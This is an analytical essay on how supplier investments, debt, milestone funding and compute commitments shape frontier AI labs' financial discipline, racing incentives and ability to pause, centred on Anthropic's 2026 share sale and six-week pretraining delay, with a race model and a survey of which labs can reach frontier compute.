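If suppliers were overpaying for shares, outsiders would refuse to match their price. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to suppliers and outside investors at the same time. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors in the public offering had bought 1.127bn shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5bn. Anthropic received $91.6bn of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. The total is higher than the $81.3bn reported when trading began because the underwriters later used an option to buy another 147m shares. Seven chip and cloud companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) also paid $83 per share, buying $26.0bn of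 non-voting shares.

The seven buyers had agreed in advance to pay whatever price the public offering set, so they could not negotiate a flattering price for outsiders to copy, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). At that price, the suppliers had a paper gain of about $4.4bn.

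The outside investors were not especially lenient either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the valuation at about $1.5tn, below the $2tn expected earlier.

This is good evidence that suppliers did not inflate the share price directly, but they may have supported it indirectly. They provided 22% of the new money, and without them Anthropic would have had to raise less or find buyers for another 313m shares, perhaps at a lower price. Outsiders also knew that suppliers backed much of Anthropic's compute. Google's purchase is a weaker sign of confidence than it looks, because part of it fulfilled an existing obligation.

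A fair price for the shares doesn't prove that the whole exchange was fair. Suppliers also sell compute to Anthropic, so they could overpay for shares and recover the money by charging more for compute. Google, for example, is due at least $121.3bn from Anthropic, so charging 2% more than it would charge a cash customer would bring in an extra $2.4bn. Anthropic blacked out the compute prices, so outsiders can't rule this out.

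The offering may have weakened discipline in a different way, by giving Anthropic so much money. The two share sales bring its cash, short-term investments and available credit to about $264bn, before fees and any spending since September. In Jensen's terms, Anthropic had to keep persuading investors and may now be able to go years without doing so. Most of the new money came from outsiders, so suppliers are responsible for only a small part of this effect.

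Anthropic's shareholders can't easily vote for lower spending. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the directors. Investors who dislike the spending can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but that has little effect until Anthropic next needs money.

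### Do lenders charge more as exposure grows?

Careful lenders should charge a lab higher interest as it borrows more. Most of Anthropic's chip debt is in senior notes that rest on Broadcom's credit instead of Anthropic's, according to Forkast, so the interest rate on those notes can't show whether lenders are doing this. The unguaranteed junior debt is a better guide, and its cost seems to have risen, from 8.5% in June 2026 to a reported return of more than 10% in October.

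The increase also has to be large enough to affect the lab's decisions. If the increase were all interest, an extra 1.5 percentage points on about $19.5bn of junior debt would cost $290m a year. That is 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it probably wouldn't make Anthropic cancel an order.

Losing the guarantee would cost more, though perhaps not enough to matter. If the rate on October's $43.5bn of senior debt rose by 2.75 percentage points, which was the gap between junior and senior debt in June, the extra interest would be about $1.2bn a year, or less than 2% of revenue. The real cost could be higher, because lenders might charge much more to take on that much of Anthropic's risk.

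Lenders have far more power when they refuse to lend than when they raise the rate. Some banks nearly pulled out of the October deal. Their withdrawal could have delayed the chips, whereas a slightly higher rate would not have. Lenders did respond to their growing exposure, but the rate they charged probably had little effect on how much compute Anthropic ordered.

### Do milestones ever withhold money?

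A milestone tranche can impose discipline if the supplier withholds the money when the lab performs badly, so the condition has to depend on the lab's performance. Amazon's remaining $15bn depends on Amazon's own deliveries of compute, so it puts pressure on Amazon. Broadcom's $42bn of notes depends mainly on Anthropic having rent to pay, a condition a lab can meet by spending more.

Unlike Broadcom's and Amazon's money, Google's can depend on Anthropic's revenue. Forlini lists $77bn of potential financing from the three suppliers: $42bn from Broadcom, $20bn from Google and $15bn from Amazon. Google's contract covers $30bn, and Forlini's $20bn presumably leaves out the $10bn of shares that Google had an option to buy. On Forlini's figures, only about a quarter of the money could depend on Anthropic's revenue.

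There appears to be no public case of Anthropic losing money over a missed milestone. That doesn't show that the targets are too easy, because Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and a company growing that fast would have met most reasonable targets. Google's conditions will be a better test if growth slows sharply. An analyst could then compare what Google still owes with what it actually pays.

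The clearest example of a supplier holding back is Nvidia, which cut its planned investment in OpenAI from $100bn to $30bn after its chief executive had reportedly complained about a lack of discipline there. This is hard to reconcile with Grogan's claim that discipline disappears when the vendor is also the investor.

But the smaller investment may have given Nvidia less control. Nvidia first planned to pay gigawatt by gigawatt, which would have let it stop if OpenAI ran into trouble. It gave up that protection if it paid the $30bn at once. The original conditions depended on OpenAI deploying more chips, so OpenAI would have been rewarded for spending whether or not customers wanted the result.

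### Does revenue cover compute?

Revenue is the most direct evidence, since customers have no reason to pay for chips a lab wastes. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% of its $16.28bn revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. A lab with no financial discipline could have let its computing costs grow as fast as its sales.

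That share rose to 58% in the third quarter, but the quarter's $567m operating loss included $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, as Rijo reports. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn, even after paying for $5.0bn of expensive short-term compute.

The revenue has to come from customers independent of the suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute and also buy its products, so an analyst should subtract their purchases where the accounts allow. Sales through cloud companies' online marketplaces should not all be subtracted, because they include purchases by other businesses. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

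#### Which total to compare with revenue

Anthropic's current revenue covers its current compute costs, but the company has committed to buy far more compute. Published totals for these commitments range from $475bn to $900bn, mainly because they include different contracts and dates.

| Total | What it appears to include |
|---|---|
| About $475bn (Kahn) | Cloud purchases, including $389.9bn from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
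| $542bn to $567bn (Forlini) | $417bn for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and $125bn to $150bn for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630bn (Tully) | Seven large infrastructure contracts |
| Up to $750bn (Kahn) | The $475bn of cloud purchases, and leases of chips |
| About $800bn | Purchase commitments and unstarted leases at 30 June, and agreements made or changed since |
| $895.4bn (2 November) | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
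| $900.9bn (10 November) | The same measure, updated |

Some of these totals can be reconciled. The $389.9bn is the sum of Anthropic's October commitments of $114.5bn to Google, $110.0bn to Amazon and $44.9bn to Microsoft, and up to $120.5bn to SpaceX. The $475bn, the $125.2bn Broadcom lease and the top estimate of $150bn for 2028 to 2031 add up to $750bn.

The figure of about $800bn probably comes from adding $265.6bn of purchases, $321.4bn of leases and $245bn of later agreements, which total $832bn. Global Data Center Hub warns that these measures overlap and can't simply be added. Anthropic's own totals from November avoid this problem.

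Forlini dates the $417bn of contracts to 31 December 2025, which is probably a mistake, because on that day Anthropic had only $54.6bn of purchase commitments and $50.2bn of leases that had not yet started.

Even Anthropic's own totals are a poor guide to what it must pay if its business shrinks. The agreements it signed with SpaceX in May are worth up to $45bn over three years, but Anthropic could give 90 days' notice and leave after paying about $3.75bn. Its take-or-pay commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are firmer, though Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver.

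#### How much growth the commitments need

The payment dates matter more than the total for a test of discipline. About $70.7bn of the $900.9bn is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6bn by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67.8bn a year, slightly less than its commitments for the next 12 months. If revenue stayed at that level until the end of 2030, it would total about $288bn, less than two-thirds of the $451.6bn in commitments. Revenue would have to grow steadily by about 22% a year to match the commitments. It would have to grow by about 54% a year to keep them at 55% of revenue, the share that compute took in the first half of 2026. Anthropic will probably buy other compute too, so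 the growth it needs is somewhat higher.

These rates are low compared with Anthropic's recent growth, which was 47% in the third quarter alone, but still very high for a company of its size. By June, customers had contracted for $10.8bn of purchases, which would cover only 15% of the next 12 months' commitments even if all of it arrived in time. Kahn reports that Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimums for several years.

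So far, customers have used their freedom to buy more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, meaning its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Around 250 customers had each spent more than $10m in the previous 12 months. These figures are encouraging, but customers that can increase their spending ninefold in a year can presumably cut it quickly too.

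S&P Global wrote in February 2026 that frontier labs had committed to spending several times their most optimistic revenue forecasts. That assessment now looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, though it may fit OpenAI better. S&P Global estimated that OpenAI had committed more than $1tn over ten years, or about $100bn a year, when its annualised revenue was around $25bn.

In December 2025, Amodei described an internal form of financial discipline. He said that Anthropic planned its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. But Anthropic has made most of its current commitments since then. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts, and a company that is too optimistic about its prospects will set its 10th percentile too high.

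A simple stress test gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic could continue after a serious mistake. Suppose its revenue halved to about $34bn a year and stayed there, while it paid all its commitments on schedule and raised no new money. Suppose also that its other cash costs stayed at their third-quarter rate of roughly $22bn a year. Starting with about $264bn, it would run out of money in a little under three years. Broadcom's $42bn of notes would add about five months, if Anthropic could still use them.

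## How to judge whether easier finance speeds a race or makes slowing harder

Anthropic has enough cash to get through a long fall in revenue. But a lab may also want to slow down while its sales are growing, because it thinks its next model could be dangerous. How it pays for compute affects how easily it can slow down.

More capital can make labs go faster, and fixed obligations can make it costly to stop, but either can be true without the other. Critics of AI finance often treat the two as one claim. A lab that sells $50bn of shares for cash can buy compute sooner and owes no rent if it later pauses. If it instead signs a ten-year take-or-pay commitment, it may get its chips no sooner than a cash buyer, but it has to keep paying for them through any pause. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) makes a similar distinction between infrastructure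 that speeds up technical progress and the financial exposure it creates if returns come late, but the paper's framework is conceptual and does not measure either effect.

The chip deals of June and October 2026 put Anthropic's compute at most about two months ahead of where it would otherwise be at the end of 2027. Frontier labs as a whole gain less than that while chips are scarce. Over several years the effect is probably larger, because suppliers build factories and data centres to fill the orders that finance makes possible.

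Racing also includes taking less care, and the months gained don't measure that.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

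A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

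s = µ / (en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity between them means less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 1, where the largest possible gap in capability is worth as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
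|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but they are not forecasts. Knowledge of capabilities makes the risk higher than complete ignorance does, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Extra teams usually raise the risk too. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. More teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

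#### What compute finance could change

A supplier's finance can change the number of teams by keeping in the race a lab that would otherwise drop out. It can also change the gap between teams. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. If a supplier's compute raises the second team's capability by 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If the leader gets the same compute instead, the risk falls to 40%. If both get it, the risk stays at 60%.

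Debt could work like enmity, because a lab that can repay its loans only by staying at the frontier has more to lose when a rival wins. With two teams in complete ignorance and µ = 1, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts safety from 1 to 0.67, so the risk rises from zero to 33%.

Large share sales also reveal information to rivals. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed roughly how much compute the company had ordered and when it would have to pay. Investors need these figures, but in the model such knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

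The model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether finance brings a dangerous system sooner. It also leaves out money, and a team can't buy more capability when it sees a rival pulling ahead. It assumes a single race with one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter, whereas real labs release competing models every few months and each lab can cause harm. The model supports the idea that close rivals take less care, but an analyst has to work out separately what a lab would lose by stopping.

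### What a six-month halt costs

Suppose a lab pays F a month for compute under contracts it can't cancel, and uses a fraction a of that compute for research and training. If it halts that work for six months, it still pays 6F, the same as if it had continued. Halting doesn't add to its bill, but it also doesn't save the 6aF that a lab with cancellable contracts would save.

The lab may be able to use the freed capacity to serve customers, since the same chips can mostly do both jobs. Let v be what it earns for each dollar's worth of freed compute, after other costs, and L the monthly income it loses because its next model comes late. Then:

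net effect of a six-month halt = 6(vaF − L)

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 works out to F = $3.3bn a month. If research and training take 60% of that, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, a halt frees about $2bn of compute a month, or $12bn over six months. Suppose releasing the model late costs the lab 20% of its revenue for six months, or about $7bn at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

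| Contract | Use of the freed capacity | Saved or earned | Lost to the late model | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be cancelled | Given up | $12bn | $7bn | +$5bn |
| Fixed | Idle | $0 | $7bn | −$7bn |
| Fixed | Customers, at 50 cents per dollar | $6bn | $7bn | −$1bn |
| Fixed | Customers, at $1 per dollar | $12bn | $7bn | +$5bn |

A lab that can sell the capacity at cost is as free to pause as one that can cancel its contracts. In this example, halting is worthwhile if v is above about 0.58.

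In late 2026, v was probably at least 1 for Anthropic. It was renting $5bn of expensive short-term compute a quarter, and freed capacity could have replaced much of it. But v would fall in a slump, when customers need less compute and the lab most needs a better model to win them back.

It would also fall if every lab stopped training at once. If they all used 60% of their compute for research and training and moved all of it to customers, the supply available to customers would rise to 2.5 times its former level and prices would drop. But L would be much smaller, because no rival would be launching a better model. Whether a joint halt costs a lab more than a lone one therefore depends on whether the lab would lose more from cheaper compute or from customers leaving, and labs usually talk about customers leaving.

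The more a lab has committed to spend on compute, the more it would pay for unused chips if it halted work and left them idle. Anthropic's commitments average about $9.8bn a month from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If 60% of that pays for research and training, halting that work for six months and leaving the chips idle would mean paying about $35bn for unused compute.

Some contracts can be ended early. If Anthropic gave SpaceX the required 90 days' notice on the first day of a six-month halt, it would pay for three more months and save $3.75bn over the other three. But Anthropic might not get the capacity back afterwards, and SpaceX could give it to its own lab.

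Paying rent in notes makes a pause easier to afford at the time but more expensive in the end. The five-year Broadcom lease averages about $2.1bn a month, so rent for a six-month pause would be about $12.5bn. Anthropic could pay all of that in notes, and spend no cash on it during the pause, if it had enough of the $42bn left and had not broken the contract. At 9% interest, it would owe about $19.5bn on those notes five years later, unless they had been converted into shares.

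### How milestones can penalise delay

A lab can also lose funding by slowing down, and the amount depends on the type of milestone. Suppose a supplier will invest $5bn once a lab's annualised revenue passes $95bn. The lab is growing by 5% a month and expects to reach $100bn by December. If a model is late and the lab loses six weeks of growth, it will reach only about $93bn by then, short of the threshold.

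If the target has no deadline, a lab that is slow to reach it gets its $5bn a few weeks late, and borrowing that sum for six weeks at 9% would cost about $50m. If the target expires in December, the lab loses the whole investment and has to raise $5bn elsewhere just after missing a target. An analyst should therefore check for a deadline before looking at the size of the tranche. Google can make its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue, but Anthropic blacked out the targets.

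Delivery milestones give a lab a reason to keep adding chips, whether or not it keeps training. Amazon's remaining investment in Anthropic depends on Amazon delivering compute, so Anthropic can stop training and still receive the money as long as it keeps taking the chips. If it asked Amazon to deliver later, the money would come later too, and any deliveries after May 2029 would earn nothing. OpenAI similarly earns its AMD warrants by deploying chips, whatever it then runs on them. Such terms favour a lab that pauses training but keeps adding compute, which leaves it with more compute when it starts training again.

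### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced a delay of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as intended).

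*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work.

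The pause seems to have freed little compute relative to Anthropic's funds. Stopping all of Anthropic's research and training for six weeks would have freed about $2.7bn of compute at third-quarter prices, or 1% of the roughly $264bn in cash and credit available after the share sales. Only pretraining of the next model stopped, so the true figure is lower. Anthropic could also use the chips for something else. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use the compute for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. Outsiders can't tell, but the evaluators to whom Anthropic has begun giving employee-like access might be able to.

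Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The offering still raised more than $90bn. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, after dipping below the $83 offering price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence. The essay also called for a law to slow the whole industry, and investors might expect such a law to protect a leading lab.

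#### How much time it bought

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is this small largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

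In the same model, a waiting period before internal use has a larger effect. Anthropic now waits 14 days before its researchers can use a new, more capable model to help develop later ones. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout AI's takeover of AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Using the project's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

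All these figures depend on a contested model of how AI speeds up its own development. If they are even roughly right, Anthropic chose a delay that cost it little and barely slowed it. The delay shows that $900bn of commitments did not prevent a short pause by a lab with plenty of cash. A six-month halt, or one during a slump, would be a much harder test of whether a lab can pause despite such commitments.

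#### What the filing says about slowing alone

In October, Anthropic had sounded less willing to act alone. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that the company would let outside evaluators in, but that other steps to pace frontier development had to apply across the industry. He also understood Anthropic's core plan to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, and thought the company expected to lose to rivals otherwise. The six-week delay goes a little further than his reading suggests.

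The prospectus also contains the clearest link between commitments and speed. In a passage quoted by Kahn, Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its compute. Better models are its main way of doing that. If the lab can't pay its lenders and suppliers without releasing models faster, it has a reason to speed up even if they never ask it to.

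Still, the people who make these decisions mostly blame competition. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible, and he does not list debt as a reason. These explanations aren't conclusive, since executives have little reason to tell new shareholders that rent drives their safety decisions, but rivalry would remain if the debts disappeared.

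### Would less finance mean less racing?

Money can make caution easier. A lab with three months of cash has to release its next model on time or fail. Anthropic could bear the $7bn loss in the idle-chips example many times over, and it can afford to move senior researchers away from making models more capable. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

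Equity makes it easier for a lab to pause than debt does, because shareholders can't demand repayment during the pause. Anthropic's shareholders have particularly little power to object to one. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A supplier that held non-voting shares and opposed a delay would have to rely on its contracts. The pressure against slowing in a round-trip investment therefore comes mostly from the compute the lab has promised to buy, and an analyst should examine that commitment before the supplier's stake.

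A rich, cautious lab may not slow the race. Amodei argues that a leading lab can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too, and that even Anthropic's own standards are far too low. In the race model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer only if the other teams can't respond, but real rivals can seek more chips from their own suppliers.

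Some rivals don't need suppliers' money. Google can pay for chips with income from its other businesses, and a day before Amodei's essay its AI lab, Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Banning equity-for-compute deals would therefore hurt OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Google. In the race model with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, going from five teams to three cuts the risk from 80% to 67%, but the model assumes that all teams would be equally careful in the same position. If the excluded labs were the more careful ones, the ban could make things worse.

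Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if one lab wins the race and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a worse choice for that lab than continuing, even though continuing carries a 20% chance of disaster. Every lab can believe it is the safer one, though they can't all be right.

### Suppliers as enforcers of a slowdown

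A joint slowdown would avoid that problem, and it might be easier to enforce because compute comes from only a few suppliers. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sells chips to much of the industry, and Broadcom plans to support compute for both labs. A government that wanted to limit frontier training would find it easier to check a handful of suppliers than every developer.

To support a slowdown, chipmakers could postpone deliveries, and cloud companies could report or limit how much compute each lab uses. Both could also agree in advance to suspend take-or-pay bills and revenue deadlines during an official slowdown, so that a lab would not go broke by complying. An analyst who sees a contract should check for such a clause.

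Postponing chip deliveries would take effect slowly. If a lab's compute normally triples each year, six months without new chips would leave it with about 58% of the compute it would otherwise have had, but no less than it started with. Only the companies that run the data centres could reduce the compute already in use.

Those companies might also have trouble telling what labs use the compute for. Lifland favours capping the compute that labs use for AI research over blocking particular models. A cloud company knows how many chips a lab rents, and could probably recognise a very large pretraining run. Thousands of small experiments would be harder to tell from ordinary customer traffic, so a cap on research compute would need the lab's cooperation or inspectors inside the lab.

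Suppliers also have little reason to restrict supply voluntarily, because they would lose sales. If they agreed among themselves to do it, they would risk breaking competition law unless a government had authorised the agreement. Google would be enforcing limits on its own competitors. Broadcom is in the most awkward position because, if a slowdown left Anthropic unable to pay its rent, Broadcom could owe lenders up to about $72.5bn under its guarantees. A government that ordered a long halt would therefore have to decide who pays the rent on the idle chips, or expect Broadcom and its lenders to fight the order.

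## How to tell who gains access to the frontier and who is left out

Suppliers influence which labs can compete at the frontier. When a supplier accepts shares from a company that could not otherwise afford a large cluster of chips, it may be adding a competitor or deciding who the competitors are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes a fear that deals among the dominant AI companies are creating "kingmakers".

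To tell whether a lab has gained access to the frontier, an analyst can compare its compute with the leading labs' on the same date, then ask whether anyone without chips to sell would have paid for that compute.

### Four groups of labs

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the lab xAI, own large amounts of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and have relied on suppliers for part of their funding. A few new labs with famous founders have raised large sums with little or no revenue. The rest include universities, Chinese labs and smaller companies such as Mistral in France.

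Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest US AI developers used at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Group | Compute used | 90% range | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Financed by suppliers | 1.74m | 1.25m–2.19m | 100% |
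| Google DeepMind | Owner | 1.58m | 1.01m–2.55m | 91% |
| Anthropic | Financed by suppliers | 1.19m | 0.84m–1.72m | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Owner | 1.00m | 0.61m–1.64m | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | Owner | 0.62m | 0.55m–0.70m | 35% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | New lab | No estimate; 1 gigawatt planned from 2027 | | |
| Mistral | Everyone else | No estimate; 44-megawatt site planned for 2026 | | |

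OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9m H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the 3.2m used by the three owners. If chips go into service about three months after they are sold, roughly 16m were operating worldwide, so the two labs used about 18% of the world total and all five used about 38%.

Much of the other 62% already runs recommendation systems, smaller models and other companies' software, so it isn't all free for new labs to use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A new lab will therefore often have to rent compute from a company that trains competing models.

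Companies that own chips can also reallocate them more easily. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's total at around 5m H100-equivalents, about three times what Google DeepMind was using. Google could give DeepMind more without persuading an investor, although it would have to take the chips from cloud customers or its other products. SpaceX rents one data centre to Anthropic and, according to its prospectus as quoted by Willison, trains its Grok 5 model at another.

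### Thinking Machines Lab: a gigawatt before a frontier model

Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting early in 2027. Nvidia also made a "significant investment" in the lab, but neither company gave the amount. The Next Web (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the chip supply alone was worth tens of billions of dollars.

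The lab had little that would have persuaded a bank to lend to it. It had about 120 employees and one product, Tinker, a tool for customising AI models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). Tinker had been out for about five months, so its sales were presumably tiny compared with the roughly $38bn upfront cost of a gigawatt of compute. The lab had not released a frontier model, and three of its co-founders had left for Meta or OpenAI.

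Thinking Machines also needed compute before 2027. In April it signed a separate cloud deal with Google, reportedly worth "single-digit billions", according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026). Google is using Nvidia's GB300 chips for this deal, so the lab has two suppliers but still relies mainly on Nvidia's hardware.

#### What the lab built without the gigawatt

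In July the lab released its first large model, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Inkling is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run or modify the model. It has 975bn parameters but uses only 41bn at a time, and the lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

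6 × 41bn × 45tn = about 1.1 × 10^25 operations

If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could do this in about 32 days. At the roughly $1.80 per H100-hour implied by OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill, that would cost about $14m. Experiments, failed runs and later training stages must have added a great deal to that cost. Still, the lab could train a large model before any of its gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity was due. Nvidia's cash may have helped it rent the chips.

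#### Can it pay for the gigawatt?

*Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September the lab was in talks to raise $5bn to $6bn, about half of it from Nvidia. The deal would value the lab at $40bn or more before the new money. The details came from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко) reports that the lab was still preparing the round in November, by which time a third of its team had left.

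Even $6bn would pay for the full gigawatt for only five and a half months at OpenAI's 2025 rental price of about $13bn a year per gigawatt. Thinking Machines will need fast-growing revenue, much more investment, or somebody willing to buy the chips and lease them to it. The March announcement leaves open who will own the systems.

The proposed round is one way to check whether Nvidia is acting as a kingmaker. Accel, a venture-capital firm that doesn't sell chips, was in talks to lead the round. If Accel pays the same price as Nvidia, at least one outside investor will have judged the lab worth backing, though Nvidia's support may have made Accel more willing to invest.

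If the whole gigawatt is running at the end of 2027 and OpenAI then has 12 gigawatts, Thinking Machines will have about 8% of OpenAI's power capacity. Its compute could be a somewhat higher percentage of OpenAI's because its chips would be newer. By comparison, SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs in the table, had 35% of OpenAI's compute.

### Other labs with famous founders

Nvidia took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, the lab, led by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had no product. The lab said the money would let it multiply its compute by ten within 12 months. If it does, and OpenAI's compute quadruples over the same period, its compute would grow 2.5 times relative to OpenAI's, for example from 1% of OpenAI's compute to 2.5%.

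FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, has made estimates for several other new labs. Its median estimate for Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and other prominent AI researchers launched in August 2026, is 0.21 gigawatts, about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Its estimate for Reflection AI is 0.12 gigawatts, and it gives about a 25% chance that a larger company will buy Reflection mainly for its staff.

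Famous founders can also raise money without promising to buy chips. AMI Labs raised $1.03bn in March 2026, and by mid-October it had announced no compute contract of a stated size. Labs with famous founders might therefore have raised some money without suppliers, so an analyst should not credit suppliers with all of these labs' compute.

### Mistral: outside equity and a bank loan

Mistral, founded in 2023, has paid for compute differently. Its early rounds were all equity, and its primary investor is ASML, according to Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure*. ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips. It gains a little when anyone orders AI chips, but it doesn't sell compute to Mistral, so its stake is closer to an outside investor's than to a round-trip investment.

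In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830m from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris, as The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026) reports. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, calls the loan Europe's first limited-recourse financing of AI chips. In such a loan, lenders rely mainly on the project's assets and income for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the borrower's business.

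Mistral's loan comes to about $60,000 per chip. At $38bn a gigawatt, a 44-megawatt site would cost about $1.7bn, so the loan would cover roughly half. Mistral's equity presumably paid for some of the rest, unless a landlord had already paid for the building.

The banks making this loan decided whether Mistral could expand. Banks usually care more about income and collateral than about future chip orders. Politics may also have helped Mistral get the loan, since two of the lenders, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, are publicly owned French institutions, and the data centre is part of a European effort to depend less on foreign compute.

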